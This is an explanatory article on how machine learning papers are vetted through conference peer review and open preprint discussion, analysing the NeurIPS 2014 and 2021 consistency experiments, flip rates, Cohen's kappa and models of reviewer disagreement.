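# Peer review and open preprint discussion in machine learning: what each catches and what each misses

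## How a machine learning paper gets checked

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal publishes it. The most prestigious venues in machine learning are three annual conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). At each conference, a committee of a few anonymous reviewers and the more senior chairs above them decides whether to accept each submission. Authors also post most papers as preprints, which go online without peer review, usually on arXiv, a free archive that screens uploads only lightly. Anyone can then read, test and criticise them.

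Both routes carry far more papers than they did a decade ago. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. Its main track drew 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 valid ones in 2025, of which the chairs accepted 5,290, or 24.5%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR has grown faster. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report 40,458 submissions to ICLR 2027 with public ratings by 6 November 2026, against 18,791 reviewed papers the year before. The newer figure leaves out papers that authors had already withdrawn or that the chairs had desk-rejected (turned away without review).

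### From submission to decision

Under the rules in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), researchers submit a paper as a PDF with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. They leave their names off the PDF because NeurIPS uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities.

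Reviewers then "bid" by marking the submissions they would like to read. Software proposes matches based on these bids and on how similar each submission's text is to each reviewer's past papers. A dishonest reviewer can bid for a friend's paper, so NeurIPS relied less on bids in 2025. Its chairs thought the change probably introduced a different kind of noise.

Reviewing is only partly voluntary. ICLR requires anyone who is an author on three or more submissions to review at least six papers, and each submission must have at least one qualified author who reviews at least three. Papers whose authors have never published at a recognised venue are exempt, but each author may submit only one such paper. Exempt papers need reviews but supply none. ICLR found that about a fifth of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author among the reviewers.

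Three or four people usually review a paper. ICML sets a minimum of three. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ICLR papers averaged 3.8 to 4.1 reviews in the four years to 2026 and 3.09 in the early data for 2027. The 2027 total was still 125,048 reviews, or about 188 working years assuming three hours each.

A NeurIPS reviewer summarizes the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and lists questions whose answers might change the verdict. The reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). NeurIPS asks reviewers to use the two borderline scores, 3 and 4, sparingly. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Only those who choose 5 state that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and those who choose 3 ("fairly confident") state that they did not. Reviewers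 don't have to read the supplementary material, and ICLR likewise doesn't require its reviewers to read the appendix, where authors often put proofs and experimental details.

The reviews go to an area chair, a senior reviewer who weighs them and recommends a decision. NeurIPS had 1,663 area chairs for its 2025 main track, each with about 13 papers. In 2026 it began a trial, announced in *Refining the Review Cycle*, in which the area chair writes a first assessment before the authors reply. In it, the area chair tells them whether the objections look serious enough to reject the paper, or which few questions they must answer for it to be accepted.

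The authors then reply to the first reviews in a written rebuttal. At NeurIPS, the rebuttal can run to 10,000 characters per review and include new results, but the authors cannot submit a revised paper. A discussion follows, first with the authors and then without them. ICML also keeps the submission fixed and limits the exchange to three rounds of 5,000 characters each. ICLR instead lets authors upload new versions until the public discussion closes, and software marks what they changed. Reviewers may ignore changes that go far beyond the original.

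Reviewers sometimes raise a score during this exchange without having changed their minds. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores only to end the back-and-forth with authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

The area chair finally writes a recommendation and discusses it with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and tries to keep their standards consistent. The program chairs, who run the whole process, decide the hard cases. Scores guide the decision but don't determine it. In 2025 some area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and often won. After the rebuttal, others found serious problems that every reviewer had missed, and the chairs rejected some highly rated papers as a result. Some authors whose papers were rejected this way asked why they had no chance to respond. The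 chairs replied that giving everyone a fair extra round would have added weeks to a fixed schedule.

ICLR allowed only 82 days between the paper deadline and decisions for its 2027 conference. It set the deadline for 25 September 2026, released reviews on 5 November, closed the discussion with authors on 18 November and promised decisions by 16 December.

Many submissions never reach a final decision. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference, 779 desk rejections and 5,042 withdrawals. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of the valid submissions but 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision. Acceptance rates from different venues are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

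### Journals, and why conferences carry the prestige

Machine learning also has journals, which have no common submission deadline. At the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), the editor-in-chief screens a submission and passes it to an action editor, who picks three reviewers and makes the decision. JMLR's *Information for Authors* allows much longer papers than conferences do. It also allows extended versions of conference papers if the extension is substantial, which means more than adding the proofs that the conference paper left out.

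*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a younger sister journal, takes conference-length papers year-round. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor assigns at least three reviewers, the authors may revise the paper while responding to the reviews, and the editor then accepts it, accepts it subject to minor revision, or rejects it. TMLR differs more in its standard for acceptance than in this process. Its *Acceptance Criteria* requires convincing evidence for the claims, and findings that some readers would be interested in and could follow. Reviewers must not reject a paper because its contribution is modest or its method is not novel enough. The journal awards separate certificates to work it considers important, sometimes long after publication.

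Researchers still aim for conferences first, even though a journal can be faster. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, gave the journal's median turnaround for short papers as 97 days, compared with 126 for NeurIPS that year and more than 200 for JMLR. The preference is partly a habit inherited from computer science. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, compared citations to over 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers and concluded that the field places a high value on conferences.

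Selectivity probably matters as well. TMLR accepted 69% of the papers it decided on, or 51% if withdrawals and desk rejections are included in the total, so acceptance there distinguishes a paper less than acceptance at a conference that takes a quarter of submissions. Conferences also have the audience, and journals now send papers to them. NeurIPS gave 88 journal articles a place at its 2026 meeting, 64 of them from TMLR, to get them "increased visibility". Employers and funders add to the incentive when they treat a conference acceptance as a sign of quality. Bengio's *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* describes the resulting calendar, in which a research group moves from one deadline to the next roughly every two months.

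### The same paper as a preprint

The paper may already be public while the committee reviews it. The authors upload it to arXiv under their own names, and arXiv posts it within days, with a date that establishes when they had the result. Nobody assigns readers to it. Readers may need the method for their own work, compete with the authors, or have seen a post about the paper. Some leave public comments, which are criticisms or questions from people with no reviewing duty, on social media, forums such as Reddit, blogs or OpenReview, the website where these conferences run their reviewing.

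When readers criticize a preprint, its authors decide whether to post a corrected version, argue, ignore the critics or withdraw the paper, although arXiv keeps the earlier versions. The discussion produces no score and has no deadline for a verdict, so a lack of public criticism is hard to interpret. The preprint may be sound, or it may have had no careful readers. A review committee is slower and smaller, but at least one member has agreed to read the paper.

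Most papers are both posted as preprints and submitted for peer review, and the rules permit this. NeurIPS allows preprints that name their authors, but the posted version must not mention that it is under review there, and the chairs may treat aggressive advertising as a breach of anonymity. Reviewers must not search for the authors' names. ICLR allows an arXiv version nearly identical to the submission, and authors may post it even during the review period. The journals also accept papers posted as preprints, and TMLR's *Contact Information* lists a social media account that announces each submission.

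To judge whether an idea is new, NeurIPS reviewers also compare it with earlier work on arXiv, just as they would with published papers. For the 2026 conference, work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 generally counts as simultaneous and does not weaken a submission's claim to novelty. A February preprint that no committee has approved can therefore weaken another group's submission.

### What OpenReview makes public

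ICLR and NeurIPS both run their reviewing on OpenReview, but outsiders see very different amounts of it. At ICLR, anyone can read the submissions and their anonymous reviews while the discussion is still going on, and anyone who logs in can comment under their own name. After the decisions, every paper stays on the site with its reviews and its authors' names, even if the committee rejected it or the authors withdrew it. ICLR's chairs defend this as fair to reviewers, arguing that authors who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to have their names attached to it whatever the result.

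After the decision, NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the area chair's assessment and the discussion with the authors for accepted papers. It publishes them for rejected papers only if the authors opt in within two weeks. ICML adopted a similar rule in 2025. Roughly three in four NeurIPS submissions therefore have no public review record unless the authors choose to have one, so researchers who study how committees treat weak or unlucky papers mostly have to use ICLR data. Someone reading a rejected NeurIPS paper on arXiv usually cannot find out that NeurIPS rejected it or why.

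### Four jobs and two kinds of mistake

How well either filter works depends on what people want from it. There are at least four jobs:

- finding errors in the paper
- selecting the work that deserves attention
- helping the authors improve the paper
- stopping fraud, such as invented results or rigged reviews

When the chairs of ICLR explained why the conference reviews papers, they put selecting papers first and improving them second. They also listed reassuring non-experts that research is credible and helping institutions allocate jobs, grants and computing power. Those last two are better seen as uses of the result, since a hiring committee that counts acceptances gains something only if the reviewers selected and improved papers properly.

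Finding errors and selecting important work are easily confused because one score often has to express both. The ICLR chairs wrote that correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, while significance is a matter of the community's taste. The computer scientist Nihar Shah makes the same distinction, between ensuring rigour and picking the more interesting research, in *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*, the tutorial slides of Khuong, Guyon and colleagues (2025).

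The jobs also require different resources. One person with the right training and a free afternoon may be enough to find an error in a proof that ten hurried readers would miss. Many opinions are more helpful for judging a paper's importance, though it may still take years to become clear. Improving a paper requires a discussion with authors who are willing to change it, and a useful discussion can still end in a bad decision. Fraud is even harder for an ordinary reviewer to detect, because the reviewer sees only what the authors chose to submit. To find invented references in 2026, ICLR used software to compare each citation with bibliographic databases, and at least three people then checked every paper with suspect entries. This work is separate from reading a paper for its ideas, and a committee could do either one well and the other poorly.

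A filter can let through a paper that fails a stated standard, which is a false accept, or turn away a paper that meets it, which is a false reject. The standard has to be stated because the same decision can be right by one standard and wrong by another. A correct but minor paper that NeurIPS declines is a false reject if the standard is correctness, but a proper rejection if the standard is importance. An exciting paper with a broken proof may be a false accept if the standard is correctness, but look like a good choice for a while if the standard is importance.

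If a conference has exactly as many places as deserving submissions, each place given to a paper that falls short leaves out a deserving one, so the numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected papers are equal. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this case for ICLR 2027 from the first-round ratings. The simulation accepted 32% of papers and defined the deserving ones as the top 32% by "quality", which in the model means only what independent reviewers of a paper would agree on. About 41% of the accepted papers were not among the deserving ones, and the same share of the deserving papers were rejected, some 5,400 papers in each group. These are model results for first-round scores alone, and they cannot show whether the reviewers' shared opinion was correct.

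There is no limit on how many papers can be correct, so accepting flawed papers and rejecting sound ones need not rise and fall together. A committee that demands more proof will accept fewer wrong papers, but it will also reject more sound ones whose authors could not supply that proof in time. arXiv is near the other extreme. It rejects few sound papers and lets many flawed ones appear. Readers then choose what to read, so a good paper may go unread, which is the closest arXiv usually comes to a false reject.

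## The NeurIPS experiments: two committees, one paper

A conference can measure how much its decisions depend on the choice of reviewers by sending the same papers to two committees that don't communicate and comparing their decisions. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021, each time with about a tenth of its submissions. Each duplicated paper needs twice as many reviewers. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counts these two experiments as the only direct measurements of how often different reviewers would have reached a different decision.

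The experiments measure consistency, not accuracy. Two committees may agree because a paper is good or because they share a prejudice. In *The NIPS Experiment*, for example, Price (2014) recommends double-blind review even though hiding authors' names probably makes committees less consistent, by stopping reviewers from all favouring the famous ones.

### Splitting the committee in 2014

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 conference, then abbreviated NIPS, and split its committee of 1,474 reviewers and 92 area chairs into two halves. They assigned reviewers at random but placed some senior members by hand so that both halves had experts in every area. Both halves reviewed 170 randomly chosen submissions, and the rest went to only one half each. To be fair to the authors, the conference accepted any of the 170 that either half accepted.

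Four of the 170 papers dropped out before a decision. Lawrence gives the results for the other 166 in a talk, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*. The two committees agreed on accepting 22 papers and rejecting 101. They split on the remaining 43, with one committee accepting 22 and the other 21. The disagreement rate, the share of twice-reviewed papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects, was therefore 43/166, or 25.9%. Cortes had forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%.

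Price argued that most people had misunderstood the disagreement rate of about a quarter. Someone looking at the list of accepted papers wants to know the flip rate, which is the share of those papers that a second committee would have rejected. Price knew that the two halves of the committee had disagreed on 43 papers but not how many each had accepted, and assumed an acceptance rate of 22.5%, or 37 or 38 papers each. On that assumption, each half would have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. People Price had talked to generally expected about 30%. John Langford, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, also thought that the 26% "understates the meaning". Langford called the flip rate "arbitrariness" and put it at about 60%.

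Both estimates turned out too high. The two halves had accepted 44 and 43 of the duplicated papers, more than Price had assumed. Of those 87 acceptances, 43 were for papers that the other half rejected, a flip rate of 49.4%. The early figures still circulate, and some analyses rely on them.

The two committees accepted an average of 26.2% of the 166 papers in the experiment, compared with 23.1% of papers outside it. The design may have contributed to this difference, because area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, although reviewers did not. The program chairs had told area chairs to treat these papers like any others, but *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* says they may have been slightly generous anyway. With so few papers, chance alone could also explain the difference.

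### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions, and its program chairs wanted to know whether this growth had made decisions less consistent. Their first report was *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) gives a fuller account.

The chairs picked 10% of the papers at random while assigning reviewers. Each of these papers got two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. The chairs duplicated each paper in the reviewing system and split its area chairs and reviewers at random between the two copies. A different senior area chair oversaw each copy. If a reviewer joined one copy late, the system barred them from the other. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

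Unlike in 2014, nobody told the committees about the 2021 experiment, so area chairs could not treat duplicated papers more leniently. Each paper also had its own pair of small committees, whereas the 2014 experiment compared two fixed halves of one large committee. This makes the 2021 result less dependent on how one committee happened to be divided. The 2021 sample was also five times larger.

The chairs did, however, tell the authors about the experiment just before releasing the reviews, and asked them to keep it secret and answer each committee independently. Some authors admitted that they would write a detailed rebuttal only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented only on that copy. The other copy then had a worse chance of acceptance than it would have had in a normal year. This probably added some disagreement between the committees that had nothing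 to do with the reviewers, and it may help explain why committees accepted only 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others.

As in 2014, a paper was accepted if either committee accepted it, unless the committees found what the chairs called a "fatal flaw". The conference accepted 92 papers that it would have rejected without the experiment.

The table gives the counts for both years, with rates calculated from them.

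| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one only | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Flip rate | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Flip rate expected by chance | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.330 | 0.345 |

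The 580 papers in the 2021 column include 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

### Working out the rates

In 2021 the committees for one set of copies accepted 206 of the 882 papers, and the committees for the other set accepted 195, for an overall acceptance rate of 22.7% (401 of 1,764 decisions). The two sets of committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%.

These percentages need a random baseline, meaning the disagreement to expect if the committees had accepted the same number of papers by drawing lots. Each paper would then have a 0.227 chance of acceptance and a 0.773 chance of rejection. The first committee would accept it and the second reject it with probability 0.227 × 0.773, and the reverse would happen just as often:

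2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351

So committees drawing lots would disagree on 35.1% of papers, and the real ones disagreed on 23.0%.

The flip rate is the share of acceptances where the other committee rejected the same paper. Each split paper adds one such acceptance, so the rate was 203 out of 401, or 50.6%. If papers were accepted by lot, the second committee would reject 77.3% of the papers the first accepted, the same share it rejects overall.

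The flip rate equals the disagreement rate divided by twice the acceptance rate. Lawrence's forecast of 20% disagreement in 2014, for example, would mean a flip rate of about 44% at a conference that accepts 22.5% of submissions. A reader can find the 20% reassuring and the 44% alarming without noticing that both describe the same outcome.

Huang points out that the figure 50.6% has caused confusion, because in 2014 it was the share of acceptances that the other half of the committee confirmed (44 of 87), while in 2021 it was the share that the other committee did not confirm.

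Beygelzimer and colleagues summarized the 2021 result as a 35% improvement over the random baseline. The calculation is 1 − 23.0/35.1, or 0.345. This is nearly the same thing as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how well two judges agree when they sort the same items into categories. Raw agreement can be misleading because two judges who both reject almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

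κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In 2021 the committees agreed on 77.0% of papers and would have agreed on 64.9% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.770 − 0.649)/(1 − 0.649), or 0.345.

The match with the chairs' figure follows from algebra. Disagreement is 1 minus agreement, so dividing the drop in disagreement from the chance level by that level gives the same fraction as the formula for kappa. The only difference is that the chairs based the chance level on the average acceptance rate for both sets of committees, while Cohen's version uses each set's own rate, 23.4% and 22.1%. Those rates are so close that the results agree to three decimal places.

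By this measure, the committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Why half the list can change while most decisions agree

After each experiment, some people correctly reported that half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again, and others, also correctly, that the two committees agreed on about three quarters of decisions.

In 2021 the two committees agreed on 679 of the 882 papers, but neither committee accepted 580 of those, or 85%. A conference that rejects most submissions produces many shared rejections, some of them easy, and these raise the agreement figure. The flip rate excludes them. It compares the 203 papers on which the committees split with a much smaller group, the acceptances, only 99 of which the committees shared.

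Although the flip rate was about a half, one committee's decision helped predict the other's. A paper that one committee had accepted had a 49.4% chance of acceptance by the other, more than three times the 14.9% chance for a paper that one committee had rejected. If acceptance were pure luck, both chances would have been 22.7%, and both committees would have accepted only about 45 of the same papers, less than half the actual number.

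The figure that matters to a rejected author is the 14.9%, which means that other reviewers would have accepted roughly one in seven of that year's rejected papers without any changes. This is an average, and presumably a paper just below the cutoff had a much better chance and a hopeless one had almost none. The 14.9% also counts withdrawn papers as rejected. Excluding them raises the figure to 18%.

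Luck may still have played a large part for a narrower group of papers. Price proposed a model in which committees reliably reject half the submissions as poor and flip a coin for each of the rest. It predicts that two committees will each accept 25% of papers, disagree on 25% and have a flip rate of 50%. All three figures are within about a percentage point of the full 2014 results, so the model fits those results better than it fits the 57% estimate Price had at the time. The 2021 totals also fit a model of this kind if committees always reject 54% of papers and give each of the remaining 46% an almost exactly 50% chance of acceptance.

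Price did not think this was quite right, because some very good papers must have better than even odds. In a "messy middle" version, some papers are clear accepts, others are clear rejects, and only those in between depend on luck. Price found several mixes that matched the numbers available in 2014. In one, 6% of submissions were clear accepts, 25% were clear rejects, and the rest were decided at random. Another had no clear rejects.

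A model without coin flips gives nearly the same totals. Suppose the committees' scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts its top 22.7% of papers. If the correlation between the two scores for a paper is 0.59, about what the chairs measured in 2021, each committee will accept about 51% of the papers the other accepts. The real figure was 49%. So we cannot tell from the totals whether a large group of papers is truly interchangeable or whether papers differ steadily in quality and the committees measure it imprecisely.

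### Selectivity

A conference can change its flip rate without its reviewers getting any better or worse, simply by accepting more or fewer papers. The link can be written as

flip rate = (1 − κ) × (1 − acceptance rate)

If kappa stays at 0.345, the flip rate is 62% when the conference accepts 5% of submissions, 51% when it accepts 22.7%, and 43% when it accepts 35%. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* similarly argues that when a conference accepts a small share of submissions, even a little inconsistency changes a large part of the list of accepted papers, particularly because the cutoff often falls among many papers of similar quality.

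In practice kappa doesn't stay constant either. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and gives a few of them a talk, either full (an oral) or short (a spotlight). In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other chose 25, and they agreed on 3. If the conference had consisted only of orals and spotlights, 48 of the 54 choices would have been rejected by the other committee. That is a flip rate of 89%, compared with 97% for random selection.

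Beygelzimer and colleagues first reported this as a 3% improvement over the random baseline. The correct figure is 8%, since the committees disagreed on 5.4% of papers and would have disagreed on 5.9% by chance. Both figures are far below the 35% improvement for ordinary acceptance. The bell-curve model predicts about 7 shared papers here, but there were 3. This suggests that committees are worse at telling excellent papers from good ones than at telling good papers from poor ones, although a gap of four papers could also be due to chance.

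Many of the papers that only one committee honoured would still have been posters at the other. But spotlights were no more likely than accepted papers in general to be accepted by the other committee, though the numbers are small. One committee rejected 13 of the other's 25 spotlights, and the other rejected 13 of 23, or 54% in all, compared with 50.6% for all accepted papers.

To estimate the effect of less extreme changes in selectivity, the chairs used a form on which area chairs could mark an accepted poster as one the conference might bump down to rejection, or a rejected paper as one it might bump up to acceptance. Rejecting all the marked posters would have cut the improvement over chance from 35% to 25%, but accepting all the marked rejections would have left it at 35%. The chairs concluded that a much more selective NeurIPS would be noticeably more arbitrary, while one that accepted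 more papers might not be appreciably less arbitrary.

François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, had been more hopeful about accepting more papers. François analysed the 2014 experiment with a "reject or flip a coin" model, much like Price's. The model assumes that a certain share of submissions meets basic standards such as correctness and novelty, that committees reject the rest, and that luck decides which qualifying papers are accepted. François estimated that share at 56%, with a range from 34% to 83%, and suggested raising the acceptance rate towards it, since under the model a conference that accepted every qualifying paper would leave nothing to luck. The estimate uses the superseded 60% flip rate, and the final counts would put the share at about 52%.

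The 2021 data give this proposal little support. In François's model, accepting more papers should raise agreement beyond chance, because the conference rejects fewer papers that qualify. The looser cutoff produced no such gain, but the change was modest and the marks behind it were imperfect. Area chairs sometimes changed a decision late without updating the mark, so a few rejected papers were still marked as ones the conference could "bump down". A much higher acceptance rate would still lower the flip rate, but that would happen even if committees chose papers at random.

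The same marks show how many disagreements were near misses. The chairs recounted the results, treating a split as agreement if the accepting committee had said the paper could be bumped down, or if it had accepted the paper as an ordinary poster and the rejecting committee had said it could be bumped up. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, so in about 60 of the 203 splits at least one area chair had said that the decision could go the other way. The 16.0% should not be compared with the random baseline of 35.1%, because committees deciding at random would also disagree less often under the looser rule.

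Comparisons between conferences have the same problem. In the simulation of ICLR 2027 by Arbuzov and colleagues, a second run with new reviewers accepted 47% of the papers accepted in the first, close to the 49% at NeurIPS in 2021. But the simulated conference accepted 32% of its papers, so chance alone would have reproduced 32% of the list, compared with 23% at NeurIPS. Kappa is about 0.22, well below the NeurIPS figure, although the simulation used only first-round scores.

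### How precise the results are

The 2014 experiment was small, so *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* estimates a range for its result. Lawrence first treated every possible mix of shared acceptances, splits and shared rejections as equally likely, then updated that assumption with the observed counts of 22, 43 and 101. He estimated that if the conference had rerun its review, between about 38% and 64% of the accepted papers would have been accepted again. Random selection would have kept about 25%, which is below that range. The 2014 committees therefore did better than chance, but a rerun could still have replaced anywhere from a little over a third to nearly two thirds of the accepted papers.

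The 2021 experiment gives a narrower range. Huang resampled its 882 papers many times and estimated that a second committee would keep 43% to 55% of accepted papers. Huang resampled whole papers because the 401 acceptances came from only 302 papers, and treating them as independent would have made the estimate look more precise than it is.

The disagreement rate fell from 25.9% in 2014 to 23.0% in 2021 because the two years counted withdrawals differently. The 2014 figure excludes the four papers that dropped out, while the 2021 figure includes 118 withdrawn papers, which could not produce a disagreement. With those 118 removed, the two experiments gave almost identical results. Huang calculated a 2021 disagreement rate of 26.6% (203 of 764), and the average acceptance rate for the remaining papers was 26.2%, the same as in 2014.

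The 2021 chairs found no evidence that decisions had become more or less noisy as the conference grew. Their conclusion is fair, but the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a change of several percentage points in either direction.

### Scores, criticisms and second thoughts

The experiments also compared the scores behind the decisions. In 2014 the correlation between the two halves' scores was about 0.55. In 2021 the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If each committee's score is the sum of independent noise and a part that any committee would share, as is usually assumed, then slightly less than 60% of the variation in the 2021 averages was shared and the rest depended on who reviewed the paper. The shared part may not all reflect quality, since it would include any bias common to the reviewers. Lawrence's *Revisiting the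 Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* models the individual reviewers' scores and finds a similar split for 2014, about half subjective and half objective.

The small change from 0.575 to 0.586 matters because conferences put a lot of effort into the discussion stage. If discussion helped reviewers see what a paper was worth, two separate committees discussing the same paper should move towards the same score, but they barely did. Arbuzov and colleagues read this as a sign that the committees ended about as far apart as they had begun. Discussion can still help in individual cases, such as when one reviewer explains an error to the others, but such cases were too few, or their effects too mixed, to bring the averages much closer together.

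Committees may differ partly because their reviewers notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the reviews of 298 duplicated papers from 2021 into single claims. About a third of one committee's claims also appeared in the other's reviews in some form, but only 12% appeared in the same terms. Overall judgements, such as calling a technique incremental, recurred more often (40%) than concrete points that someone could check in the paper (31%). Two committees can evidently reach the same decision for largely different reasons. All 298 papers were accepted, so the overlap may be different for rejected papers.

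After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the split papers what the other committee had written and asked for their views. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers, but heard from both committees on only 18.

In 48% of the answers, the chairs said there had been no real disagreement and the paper was a borderline case. One area chair described this as "noise on the decision frontier". Often one committee had been a little more excited about the work or more willing to overlook its limitations. In other cases experts disagreed about the value of a contribution or the seriousness of a weakness, sometimes within a committee as well as between the two. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

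In another 45% of the answers, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair said that the other committee had been right. The 7% is low, given that the chairs had just read a second set of reviews supporting the opposite result. The program chairs suggested several reasons: opinions are hard to change once formed, borderline papers appeal to different people, and the chairs who answered may have been the more careful ones, whose decisions were better to begin with.

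Lawrence draws a more favourable conclusion, that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". A good paper that one committee wrongly rejects has a reasonable chance of success when resubmitted, whereas every committee would reject it if they all made the same mistake. Resubmission takes several months and another set of reviewers' time.

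## Why reviewers disagree and whether it is getting worse

Two reviewers can give the same paper different scores because one is harsher in general or because they hold different opinions about that paper. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, built a statistical model to separate these causes, so that a paper would not suffer for drawing three harsh reviewers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they used the model to explain why their two committees disagreed so often.

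### A model of a review score

The model treats each score, on the ten-point scale NeurIPS used that year, as a sum:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The model splits each score into the view of the paper that all its reviewers share, the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion. Leniency is the same for every paper a reviewer scores, and the reviewer's own opinion is whatever remains. Most reviewers had four papers, and each paper had at least three reviewers, so the model could compare people who had read the same work. Someone who scores below their co-reviewers on all four papers is probably harsh, while someone who does so on one paper probably dislikes that paper.

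Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to about 6,000 scores to see how much each part varies. The variance was 1.28 for the shared view, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for the reviewer's own opinion. The model assumes that the parts are independent, so the variances add up to 2.79. Leniency makes up only 9% of that total, and correcting for harsh reviewers therefore removes little of the disagreement. Once it is gone, the shared view accounts for this fraction of the variation:

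1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.502

This is the basis for the claim that half of a review score is subjective. The model predicts that the correlation between two reviewers' corrected scores equals the same fraction, because only the shared view makes their scores rise and fall together.

Cortes and Lawrence considered the predicted correlation of 0.502 consistent with the 0.55 they had observed between the two committees. But the prediction applies to single reviews, and 0.55 is a correlation between averages of about three reviews each. Averaging three reviews reduces the variance of individual opinions to 1.27/3, or 0.42, which raises the predicted correlation to 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75. The observed value is about three standard errors below 0.75.

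Estimating from the agreement between committees instead gives a much lower correlation between single reviews. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) calculated that for averages of three reviews to correlate at 0.55, the variance of individual opinion must be 2.45 times that of the shared view. Two single reviews would then correlate at 1/(1 + 2.45), or 0.29. For the 2021 experiment, Huang got 0.26 assuming four reviewers per committee and 0.32 assuming three. The shared view therefore probably accounts for closer to 30% than half of the variance in single reviews.

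Simulations also suggest that more than half of the variation in review scores is subjective. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation assumed that half was subjective, and about 63% of the accepted papers were the same when they reran it, while the real committees agreed on only about half. The simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues used the larger subjective share and gave 50.5%. The 2014 model may have overestimated agreement because reviewers on one committee read each other's reviews and discuss the paper. If their scores shift together as a result, the model treats that shift as part of the opinion shared across committees, even though another committee would not have made it.

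### Agreement is not accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part of reviewers' scores "objective quality", but the model identifies only what a paper's reviewers have in common. To adapt one of their examples, if every reviewer overvalued long lists of references, papers with long lists would get higher "quality" scores.

When one reviewer finds a broken proof that two others miss, the model attributes the low score to that reviewer's own opinion, although that score may be the most accurate of the three. The "subjective" part of a score can therefore include information the conference needs.

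### What reviewers disagree about

In 2014 NeurIPS asked reviewers to comment on a paper's technical quality, clarity, originality and significance and to give one overall score, but it did not tell them how to weigh these criteria. A reviewer who cares most about rigour may reject an original idea with thin experiments that another would accept. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that such differences explained some of the inconsistency. They suggested scoring the criteria separately and combining the scores by a rule agreed for the whole conference. NeurIPS now collects separate ratings, but each reviewer still decides how to combine them into an overall score.

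How much reviewers agree also depends on what they are asked. In 2014 they marked whether a paper might have a major impact, and the two committees' answers correlated at 0.27, about half the correlation for the main score. A yes-or-no mark carries less information than a ten-point score, which probably explains part of the gap. In 2021 reviewers could flag papers for an ethics review. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

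Reviewers with more expertise agree with each other slightly more. Arbuzov and colleagues found that at ICLR 2023, first-round ratings from two reviewers who both put their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 correlated at 0.27, compared with 0.20 for two less confident reviewers. Stated confidence is an imperfect measure of expertise, partly because it also depends on the paper. In 2014 the two committees' average confidence when reviewing the same paper correlated at 0.39, and Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clear writing made both sets of reviewers more confident. Haste may also increase disagreement. Reviews that arrived after the 2014 deadline tended to be shorter, with more generous scores and lower confidence, but the experiment was too small to show whether they made the committees less consistent.

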